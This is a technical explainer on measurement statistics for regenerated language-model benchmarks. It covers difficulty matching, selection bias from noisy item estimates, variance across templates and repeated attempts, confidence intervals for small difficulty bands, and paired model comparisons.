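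Filling gaps changes the difficulty mix, so scores on the expanded exams aren't comparable with scores on the originals. For regeneration, the same search would be more useful for writing questions in any difficulty band that falls short of its quota.

### Tuning a generator to a target

Rewriting items one at a time is unnecessary if a generator has settings that control difficulty. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes BeTaL, a method in which a language model adjusts these settings. One generator in the paper produces questions about where pieces end up after a series of moves and turns on a board. Its settings include the board size (5 to 100) and the number of each kind of move (0 to 15).

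In BeTaL, the user chooses a target accuracy for a particular model. A "designer" model proposes settings, the generator produces a small set of problems, and the target model attempts them. The designer then revises the settings based on the accuracy. After ten rounds, BeTaL keeps the settings whose accuracy came closest to the target.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the target model and goals of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, results on a larger set of problems missed the goal by an average of 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the task and designer. A random search that reused promising settings missed by 8 to 21 points. Each experiment ran only three times, and many of the confidence intervals were wider than the differences between methods.

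A miss of 5 to 13 points is acceptable when the goal is to make a saturated benchmark harder, but it is too large for a replacement form, since changing the mix from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 lowered the score of the model in the running example by only 5.5 points. To reduce the miss, the evaluator would need more rounds and larger trial sets.

A new form can match the old form's average accuracy and still have a different mix of easy and hard questions. For example, if every new question had a difficulty of −0.27 on the item response scale, a model with an ability of 1 would score 78%, the same as on the old form, but a model with an ability of 0 would score 57% instead of 63%. It would be better to tune each difficulty band separately and check the result on several models.

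The target model must not be one that the evaluator wants to test. If a model scored 78% on the old form partly through memorization, and the evaluator tuned the new form until the model scored 78% again, the new form would be too easy. The evaluator would not see the drop in score that should have revealed the memorization.

### Why matching on noisy estimates biases the new form

Choosing items by their measured difficulty creates a less obvious problem. Suppose the old form's easy items are ones that a panel solves 90% of the time, and the evaluator wants more like them. Among 1,000 candidates, the panel would solve 200 at that rate and the other 800 only 60% of the time. The evaluator doesn't know which are which, so the panel makes ten independent attempts at each, and the evaluator keeps every item with at least nine successes:

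| True solve rate | Candidates | Chance of passing | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 74% | 147 |
| 60% | 800 | 4.6% | 37 |

A fifth of the kept items are harder ones that passed the 90% cutoff by chance. The panel succeeded on 94% of the recorded attempts at the kept items, but its true solve rate on them is 84%. New attempts would reveal this gap, but rechecking the original ten can't, because they were used to select the items. With 40 attempts per item and the same cutoff, almost none of the harder items would pass.

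This happened in an attempt to reproduce ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of tuning models to the same test images had inflated the models' scores. They collected new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site the original project had used, and followed the original procedure closely.

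To match difficulty, they used the selection frequency, which is the share of paid online annotators who agree that a photograph shows its labelled object. At least ten people judged each image. The researchers then sampled new images so that their selection frequencies followed the original distribution. They also built two sets with clearer images:

| How they chose new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
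|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images averaged 0.71, so the matched set looked slightly easier. Yet models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. Recht and colleagues doubted that tuning to the old images caused the drop, because the ranking of models hardly changed and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. They suspected that the new images were slightly harder in a way their matching had missed.

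Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies. The pool of Flickr photographs probably contained many more unclear images than ImageNet, which had already been filtered. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a new image than for an ImageNet image with the same measurement.

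They illustrate the effect with a simple model in which true frequencies follow a Beta$(\alpha+1, \beta)$ distribution in the old test and a Beta$(\alpha, \beta)$ distribution in the candidate pool. With $n$ annotators per image, the matched set is a mixture:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{old}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, the unfiltered pool has 29% of the weight with ten annotators and 9% with forty. No finite number of annotators reduces its weight to zero.

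Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new annotators judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder despite the matching. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained. There was also no longer clear evidence that gains on the old test were larger on the new one, since the estimated ratio of new gains to old fell from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09).

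The new annotators had to meet stricter requirements than the original ones, which might have affected the comparison, but the bias also showed up in the original data. Matching with five annotators per image instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points. When the researchers matched on five annotators' judgments and checked the result against the remaining annotators' judgments, the true average frequency was 2 to 3 points lower than it had seemed.

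If most candidate questions for a regenerated language-model benchmark are harder than the old ones, the new version will be too hard, and an uncontaminated model will look as if it had memorized the old version. If most are easier, the new version will be too easy and may hide real memorization.

The remedy is to select items using one set of panel results and measure the finished form's difficulty with another. If a program generates the questions, the evaluator can instead estimate the solve rate of each template or setting from several hundred instances, set a quota for each template or setting, and accept any valid instances the program produces. Chance variation in the panel's results on a particular instance then has no effect on whether that instance is included.

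## Why scores differ from one draw to the next

A model can score differently on two forms with the same difficulty mix. Part of the difference comes from the choice of templates, since a model may be good at Sophie's toy problem and bad at the cook's shrimp problem. The choice of instances also matters, because a model that gets 209 − 89 right may get 433 − 246 wrong. A model can also get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

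### The variance formula

Suppose a form has $t$ templates with $m$ instances of each, and the model makes $k$ attempts at every instance. If the evaluator draws the templates at random from a large pool, the variance of the score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{t} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{tm} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{tmk}.$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ measures how much the model's average solve rate differs between templates, $\sigma_I^2$ measures how much its solve rate differs between instances of one template, and $\sigma_A^2$ measures how much its results differ between attempts at one instance. The standard deviation of the score is the square root of the total.

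Each denominator is the number of separate draws from the corresponding source of variation. For a form with 100 templates, four instances of each and one attempt per instance, the denominators are 100 for templates, 400 for instances and 400 for attempts. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, prove a version with two terms, one for questions and one for attempts. Splitting the question term into one for templates and one for instances gives the formula above.

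If the answers are simply right or wrong, the three variances add up to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.17 for a model that solves 78% of items. Say that templates account for 0.08 of this, instances for 0.03 and attempts for 0.06. The table shows the resulting variance in squared percentage points:

| Form | Model answers | Templates | Instances | Attempts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 instance, 1 attempt | 100 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 points |
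| 100 templates, 1 instance, 4 attempts | 400 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 points |
| 100 templates, 4 instances, 1 attempt | 400 | 8.0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.2 points |
| 400 templates, 1 instance, 1 attempt | 400 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.1 points |

More attempts per item shrink only the attempt term, more instances also shrink the instance term, and more templates shrink all three. The last row agrees with the 2.1-point standard error in the running example, which assumed 400 independent items.

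An extra attempt and an extra instance each require one more model answer, but the extra instance reduces more of the variance. Since generating instances takes almost no work, asking the same question again is rarely the best way to make a score more precise. New templates help most, but somebody has to write them.

### The design effect

The penalty for taking several items from one template depends on how alike those items are. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation $\rho$, here the share of the variance in item results that lies between templates:

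$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_I^2 + \sigma_A^2/k}.$$

Compared with a form whose items all come from different templates, a form with $m$ items per template has a variance larger by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits Leslie Kish with introducing this factor, the design effect, for survey sampling in 1965. If $\rho$ is 0, instances of one template are no more alike than any other items, and the factor is 1. If $\rho$ is 1, the model either solves every instance of a template or fails them all, so extra instances add no information and the factor is $m$.

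With 10 templates, 10 instances of each and $\rho = 0.74$, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66. The standard deviation grows by a factor of the square root of this, 2.77, so the 100 items give only about as much precision as 13 independent ones.

Even a tiny $\rho$ can matter if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, an academic knowledge test with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. For the score gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard, the median intraclass correlation within subjects was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. One pair of models had a design effect of 31.5 because most of the gap between them came from a few subjects.

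### Ten templates or a hundred

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured what happens when an evaluator takes the same number of GSM-Symbolic problems from fewer templates. The study used 20 instances of each of 250 templates, both ordinary ones and harder versions with added clauses. A small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted every problem 64 times.

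From these stored answers Qiu could simulate as many evaluations as needed. Each one consisted of 100 problems with 16 attempts at each, always with 40 problems from the easiest of the three levels and 30 from each of the other two. Only the number of templates changed. Over 1,000 draws of each arrangement, the results were:

| Templates × instances | Standard deviation of the score | How often a naive 95% interval contained the true score |
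|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The true score here is the model's average over the whole pool of problems, weighted by level. The naive interval treats all 100 problems as independent, so it stayed about 13.5 points wide in every arrangement while the actual spread of scores more than tripled. With ten templates, the interval missed the true score about half the time, and an evaluator could not have detected this from the interval alone.

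The standard deviation grew by a factor of 3.5, more than the 2.77 that the design effect gives for $\rho = 0.74$, because the pool of templates was small. A form with 100 different templates used a large share of the pool, so the selection varied less from form to form and the 2.7-point figure was unusually low. If a form used every template in the pool, the choice of templates would add no variance. The template term therefore needs an extra factor of $1 - t/T$, where $T$ is the number of templates available. Qiu applied this factor separately at each difficulty level.

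With this correction, a pilot predicted the increase well. Qiu estimated the variances from templates based on 15 of the original GSM8K questions, then checked the prediction on templates based on the other 85. Over 20 ways of dividing the questions, the median predicted factor was 3.49 and the median measured factor was 3.52. Errors in individual predictions ranged from −13% to +16%. With six questions in the pilot, they ranged from −38% to +20%.

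Anyone whose ten templates represent a much larger pool should still widen the naive intervals by a factor of 2.77. Doing so raised the intervals' coverage on the 85 held-out questions from 54% to 93%.

The pilot took 2,560 model answers, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation, so a pilot makes little sense for a single test. It makes more sense for a regenerated benchmark, because the evaluator can reuse the pilot's estimates for many forms and improve them with the results from each form.

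Qiu's GSM-Symbolic figures all come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, but $\rho$ depends on the model as well as the templates. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. They translated 100 templates into 15 languages, generated 20 instances of each, and tested 46 open models, counting reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately.

A model's score in one language had a standard error of 2.3 points, and differences between templates made up 93% of the variance. Going from 10 to 20 instances per template reduced the standard error by only 3%, and adding more could reduce it by at most another 3.4%. Halving the standard error would take about 400 templates.

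These figures imply a $\rho$ of about 0.4 between templates, well below Qiu's 0.74. Differences between the models probably explain some of the gap, and so does the number of attempts. Enevoldsen and colleagues marked one answer per instance, while Qiu averaged 16, which removes most of the attempt variance from the denominator of $\rho$. In the example above, going from 1 attempt to 16 raises $\rho$ from 0.47 to 0.70. A value of $\rho$ therefore applies only to forms with the same number of attempts per item.

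Rankings needed far fewer templates than scores did. Ten templates were enough to order the models almost as all 100 did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But these models ranged from under 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and many of the gaps between their scores were therefore large. Ten templates would do much worse at ordering closely matched models.

### Groups that matter less

Items can also share a source without being very similar. Qiu analysed the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, which takes its tasks from 12 software repositories. For a typical system, 3.4% of the variance lay between repositories, compared with about three-quarters between GSM-Symbolic templates.

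Concentrating the tasks in fewer repositories still made scores vary somewhat more. The standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 tasks drawn at random and 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two repositories. Using the results of 10 systems, Qiu predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 1.27 for the other 119 systems, and the median was 1.25. Results from three systems predicted the increase nearly as well, so an evaluator who has scored a few models on an old form may already have enough pilot data.

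Much of the difference between repositories came from task difficulty. After Qiu accounted for how often other systems solved each task, the share of variance between repositories fell to 1.2%. Weighting the results to restore the original difficulty mix also lowered the standard deviation to about 5.5 points, however many repositories the tasks came from.

Holding the difficulty mix constant therefore makes scores more stable as well as more comparable. In the running example, the differences between the solve rates of 95%, 75% and 40% account for 0.044 of the total variance of 0.17. If every template belongs to one difficulty band, quotas reduce the template variance by this amount, from 0.08 to 0.036. For a form with 100 templates and four instances of each, the standard deviation of the score drops from 3.2 to 2.4 points.

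Evaluators can easily mistake the effect of a changing question mix for the effect of similarity between items. Qiu divided the MATH-500 problems into 35 groups by subject and level, then built each form from all the problems in 12 groups. Scores varied widely, and the design effect predicted the increase in variation fairly well (3.14 times, against a measured 2.87). But when Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels constant, naive intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. Evaluators should therefore estimate $\rho$ after fixing the mix, using only the groups that will still vary between forms.

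### Reusing templates or drawing new ones

Whether the template term belongs in the calculation depends on the question. Suppose a model takes two forms built from the same templates. If the form happens to include many templates that suit the model, both scores are too high by the same amount, and subtracting one from the other removes the error. The variance of the difference is then

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_I^2}{tm} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{tmk}\right).$$

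If the evaluator draws new templates for the second form, the errors are independent and the variance of the difference gains another $2\sigma_T^2/t$.

Using the same templates in both forms can make the difference between their scores much less variable. The earlier model scored 78% on one form and 74% on the next. If each form has four instances from each of 100 templates, then with the variances used above, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points when the forms share their templates and 4.5 points when they don't. A four-point drop would be fairly unusual with shared templates but unremarkable without them.

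An evaluator may have to replace a few templates, for instance when small ones run out of unused instances. If two forms share a fraction $f$ of their templates, the replacements add $2(1-f)\sigma_T^2/t$ to the variance of the difference between their scores. Replacing 10 of the 100 templates raises the standard deviation of that difference from 2.1 to 2.5 points, so occasional replacements do little harm.

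Mirzadeh and colleagues used the same 100 templates in all 50 of their GSM-Symbolic forms, so the spread of scores among those forms shows how much a score depends on names and numbers, but not how much it would change with a different 100 templates. Claims about grade-school mathematics in general require an estimate of this template variance.

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. If an experiment shows that people react differently to ten nouns and ten verbs, the difference may be due to those 20 words rather than to nouns and verbs in general. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found the same error in brain-imaging research. In most of the datasets they examined, the standard analysis had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% because it ignored variation between the pictures or words that people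 saw. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, apply the same reasoning to GSM-Symbolic by resampling whole templates instead of individual questions.

Sometimes only the particular questions matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the goal is to learn the answers to those questions.

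Ignoring the distinction between new problems and a fixed set can produce an interval that is wrong for both. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode. Treating each model's 495 results as independent gave intervals that were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems of the same kind and about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems themselves.

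The prompt can also vary between evaluations. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes separate terms for this variation in its analysis. Using the same prompt with every form keeps most of it out of the comparison.

### When the model takes the same test twice

To measure attempt variance directly, an evaluator has to give a model the same items repeatedly. Zhang, Cai and Chen collected 50 answers to every question from four open models released in 2024. The table compares the gap between each model's best and worst runs on GSM8K's test questions with the gap to expect if every answer varied independently, calculated from the standard errors in their paper:

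| Model | Measured gap | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Ministral 8B | 3.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.6 points | 3.1 points |

The variance formula works well for Qwen and Ministral, but the gap for the smaller Llama model is six times as large as the formula predicts. Something probably affected entire runs, such as a technical fault or a change in how the model formatted its answers. The formula has no term for such effects, and a single run would not reveal them.

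In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, as well as 10 reasoning strategies with one model, on six tasks including mathematics, programming and writing sonnets. They ran each combination 30 times. A reasoning strategy is a procedure such as writing out the steps or searching through several possible solutions. On a task that requires combining facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so someone who ran each strategy once would have had nearly a one-in-four chance of not seeing the better one win.

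Shifts affecting a whole run accounted for only about 1% of the variance in item scores. Repetition may still matter, because about a quarter of the variance remained unexplained after accounting for the task, the item, the model or strategy, the run and the amount of text generated. Much of this remainder is probably randomness in the answers to individual items, which the attempt term measures.

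Coding agents' scores also vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

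That agent's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With 500 tasks, variation between attempts at the same task therefore accounted for roughly half of the variance in its individual results, so averaging several runs would make its score noticeably more precise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports the researchers' calculations that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

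### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word, does not eliminate attempt variance. At a temperature of 0, the model should always pick the most probable word and give the same answer every time, but small rounding differences and the way servers process requests together can change a word, which then changes the rest of the answer. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations above 1.5 points at temperature 0, and Potatmitis and colleagues found about as much variation there as at 0.7.

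Lowering the temperature can also change the ability the benchmark measures. One of the coding agents solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 but 20.4% at 0.

Even if temperature 0 made a model's answers fully repeatable, it might only move the variance from attempts to questions. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. The variance is then 1/12 between questions and 1/6 between attempts. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets half of the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. The variance between attempts disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4. The total for a single attempt is still 1/4, and repeated attempts can no longer reduce any of it.

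### How much repetition is worth

In Miller's example at normal temperature, four attempts per question would cut the variance of the score by half, and unlimited attempts would cut it by two-thirds. Repetition can help much less on real tests. For the LeetCode problems, Zhou, Wen and colleagues calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so there was little randomness to average away. The runs used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and repetition might help more at higher settings.

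They also calculated that, with their variances, another attempt at an existing problem is a better use of money than a new, verified problem once the new problem costs more than about 3.5 model answers. A handwritten programming problem easily costs that much, but a new instance from a working generator usually doesn't.

When two models take the same form and only the gap between their scores matters, much of the question variance cancels because both face the same hard questions. The randomness in their answers remains. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that this randomness typically contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, the standard error of the gap between two typical models was about 6 points when Wang ignored the shared questions and 4 after accounting for them. Averaging repeated answers as well reduced it to 1 or 2 points.

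Repeating some items is also the only way to estimate the attempt variance separately from the instance variance. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their problems gave a usable estimate for the other half. Running the model a few times on one form of a regenerated benchmark would show how much of the difference between later forms could come from variation in the model's answers alone.

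## Confidence intervals by sample size and difficulty band

A 400-item form gives a fairly precise total score, but if only 80 items are hard, the score on those is much less certain. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model does on hard problems therefore needs a confidence interval for each difficulty band as well as for the total.

### The standard error and the number of items

Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model gets an item right with probability $p$, the average result is $p$. A right answer is $1-p$ above that average and a wrong one is $p$ below it, so the variance, which is the average squared distance, is

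$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variances of independent items add up, so the number of right answers out of $n$ has a variance of $np(1-p)$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. Dividing by $n$ turns the count into an accuracy and gives the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The half-width of a 95% interval, the distance from the score to either end, is 1.96 standard errors:

| Items | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 80% | Accuracy 95% |
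|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | ±11.1 points | ±6.0 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±7.8 points | ±4.3 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±3.9 points | ±2.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±2.5 points | ±1.4 points |

Quadrupling the number of items only halves the width of the confidence interval. At 80% accuracy, a model gets 80 of 100 items right, give or take 4, and 320 of 400, give or take 8. The scatter in the count only doubles because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel, so it falls from 4% to 2% of the test.

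High precision requires many items, about 6,150 for an interval of ±1 point at 80% accuracy. If several items come from the same template, the evaluator also has to multiply the variance by the design effect.

### Small sets and scores near 0% or 100%

The table's entry for 50 items at 95% accuracy implies an interval from 89% to 101%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the method is flawed.

The method assumes that scores scatter symmetrically in a bell curve (the normal approximation), but near 100% a score can fall much further than it can rise. The method also calculates the standard error from the observed score, so a lucky high score produces a narrow interval. A model that gets everything right receives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if its accuracy were known exactly.

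A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets all 30 items right in 21% of 30-item draws. Over many such draws, only about 78% of the nominal 95% intervals would contain the true accuracy.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the problem more broadly by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly from 0% to 100% and generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The normal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with smaller sets.

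The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, also performed poorly. When a model has a perfect score, every resample is perfect too, so the interval has zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy instead of from the score. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$, this gives

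$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The other is a Bayesian credible interval. It starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely, which is then updated with the results. After $S$ right answers out of $n$, the updated distribution is Beta$(1+S,\ 1+n-S)$, and the interval is its middle 95%. Given the starting assumption, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval.

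For 29 right answers out of 30, an observed accuracy of 96.7%, the methods give:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 90.2% to 103.1% |
| Wilson | 83.3% to 99.4% |
| Bayesian, Beta(30, 2) | 83.3% to 99.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 82.8% to 99.9% |

When a model answers 29 out of 30 items correctly, the normal interval differs most from the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals at the lower end. It excludes an accuracy of 85%, which the result doesn't justify. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, Wilson intervals from 30 items would contain that value about 94% of the time, compared with 78% for normal intervals. Clopper–Pearson intervals guarantee at least 95% coverage, but they are usually wider than necessary.

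The Bayesian interval depends on its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues tested it with true accuracies clustered in a narrow range, the intervals were too wide for small question sets but improved quickly as the sets grew.

The choice of method hardly matters for the total score in the running example. For 312 right answers out of 400, the Wilson interval runs from 73.7% to 81.8% and the normal interval from 73.9% to 82.1%. The choice does matter for small bands and for any band where a model answers almost every question correctly.

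### The interval for a form with quotas

The formula for a single accuracy treats all 400 items as a random draw from one pool. In such a draw the number of hard items would itself vary, typically by about 8 either way from 80. Fixed quotas remove that variation. If $w_b$ is the share of band $b$ in the intended mix, $n_b$ the number of items drawn from it and $\hat p_b$ the model's observed accuracy on them, the estimated score and its variance are

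$$\hat p = \sum_b w_b\,\hat p_b, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_b w_b^2\,\frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{n_b}.$$

To estimate the variance, the evaluator uses the observed accuracies in place of the true ones. For the running example:

| Difficulty band | Items | Accuracy | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 95% | ±3.0 points |
| Medium | 120 | 75% | ±7.7 points |
| Hard | 80 | 40% | ±10.7 points |
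| Whole test, with quotas | 400 | 78% | ±3.5 points |
| Whole test, without quotas | 400 | 78% | ±4.1 points |

Quotas narrow the total's interval from ±4.1 to ±3.5 points. Without them, the same precision would take about 536 items.

The improvement comes entirely from the differences in solve rate between bands, so it disappears if the labels don't match how difficult the questions are for models. NIST used the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to those estimates. Quotas based on such labels would leave the interval almost as wide as it is without quotas.

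The interval for the hard band runs from about 29% to 51%, three times as wide as the one for the total. The data are therefore compatible with a model that solves anywhere from under a third to half of the hard problems.

### How a stable total can hide a change

Suppose the model's developer releases an update that is better at easy and medium problems but much worse at hard ones:

| Difficulty band | Share of test | Old version | Updated version |
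|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 95% | 98% |
| Medium | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Whole test | 100% | 78% | 78% |

The expected total is unchanged, although the model's accuracy on hard items has fallen by more than a third. Even without the gains in the other bands, this 15-point fall would lower the total by only 3 points, which is less than the half-width of the total's confidence interval.

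Such a change is easier to miss when the hard band is smaller. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuleWorld, a benchmark built from invented rules. Some of its questions require a single rule, some require several independent rules, and some require a chain of two to four steps. Given 1,000 rules written in formal logic, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 98% of the single-rule questions, 86% of those with independent rules and 35% of the chained ones.

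Only about 2.3% of RuleWorld's 3.37 million questions are chained. A random sample of 400 would contain about nine, and at GPT-5.5's accuracy the confidence interval for those nine would have a half-width of roughly 31 points. The sample would give a good estimate of the overall score but almost no information about the hardest questions. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the three kinds of question separately.

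Separate scores for each difficulty band can still mislead if each is based on few questions. With 100 rules in plain English, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 34% of two-step questions, 10% of three-step ones and 12% of four-step ones. These scores are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 questions per band. If so, the model got 5 three-step and 6 four-step questions right, with Wilson intervals of 4% to 21% and 6% to 24%. A difference of one question is no reason to doubt that longer chains are harder.

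Small categories are common in other benchmarks too. Bowyer and colleagues note that FrontierMath's around 300 research-level mathematics problems are split into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

### Giving the hard band more items

If the hard band matters most, the simplest remedy is to put more hard items in the form and reweight the total to the original mix. The number of items needed for a half-width of $h$ in one band is

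$$n_b = p_b(1-p_b)\left(\frac{1.96}{h}\right)^2.$$

At a solve rate of 40%, a confidence interval with a half-width of 5 points requires 369 hard items. If the solve rate is unknown, assuming 50% gives an upper bound of 385 items.

With only 400 items altogether, some compromise is necessary. The table shows four ways to divide them:

| Easy / medium / hard items | Easy | Medium | Hard | Reweighted total |
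|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 120 / 80 (original mix) | ±3.0 | ±7.7 | ±10.7 | ±3.5 |
| 129 / 154 / 117 (best for the total) | ±3.8 | ±6.8 | ±8.9 | ±3.3 |
| 80 / 120 / 200 (more hard items) | ±4.8 | ±7.7 | ±6.8 | ±3.6 |
| 50 / 50 / 300 (mostly hard items) | ±6.0 | ±12.0 | ±5.5 | ±4.8 |

Moving 120 items from the easy band to the hard band narrows the hard band's interval from ±10.7 to ±6.8 points and widens the total's by only 0.1. This change is well worth making because half the items in the original mix are questions the model nearly always gets right, and each of those provides little information. Going further, as in the last row, is less attractive because it narrows the hard band's interval by another 1.3 points but makes the intervals for the medium band and the total much wider.

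The evaluator has to publish the reweighted score, because with 80 easy and 200 hard items the raw score would be only 61.5%.

The second row follows a rule known as Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) states it, the number of items from each group should be proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation within it. For right-or-wrong items, this means

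$$n_b \propto w_b\sqrt{p_b(1-p_b)}.$$

The rule minimizes the variance of the total, which is a different goal from measuring the hard band well.

In practice, the gain over simple random sampling is often smaller than in the running example, where the bands differ sharply. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), proportional quotas reduced the average squared error to 91.4% of its level under simple random sampling, and equal numbers per group reduced it to 90.9%. Neyman allocation reduced it to 82.8% with the true standard deviations and 83.7% with estimated ones. In the running example, the corresponding figures are 75% for proportional quotas and 66% for Neyman allocation.

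The standard deviations can't be calculated before the answers are marked because, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, they depend on which answers are correct. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, therefore first tests each model on 5% of the items in every group, then uses the results to allocate the remaining items among the groups.

Regenerating a benchmark makes this easier, because results on the old form already provide estimates of the solve rates. These needn't be precise, since $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ only varies between 0.4 and 0.5 for solve rates from 20% to 80%. Using one allocation for all models is better than adapting it to each model, as ReLE does. With adaptation, the models may answer different items, and the evaluator loses the benefit of comparing them on the same ones.

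### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose a second model takes the same 400-item form and gets 292 items right, or 73%, which puts the two models 5 points apart. If they had taken separate forms, the variances of their scores would add, giving the gap a half-width of 6.0 points, and the evaluator could not rule out that the models are equally good.

The paired method that Miller recommends calculates the difference on each item first and then the standard error of those differences. This removes the question variance that the two models share. The results might look like this:

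| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 270 | 42 |
| First model wrong | 22 | 66 |

The 336 items on which the models agree contribute nothing to the gap. If $a$ is the number of items only the first model solved, $b$ the number only the second solved, and $d = (a-b)/n$ the gap, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{a+b}{n} - d^2\right)}.$$

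With $a = 42$ and $b = 22$, the half-width is 3.9 points, so the interval for the gap runs from 1.1 to 8.9 points. Because the interval excludes zero, we can conclude that the first model is better, which we could not do from the same scores with the unpaired method.

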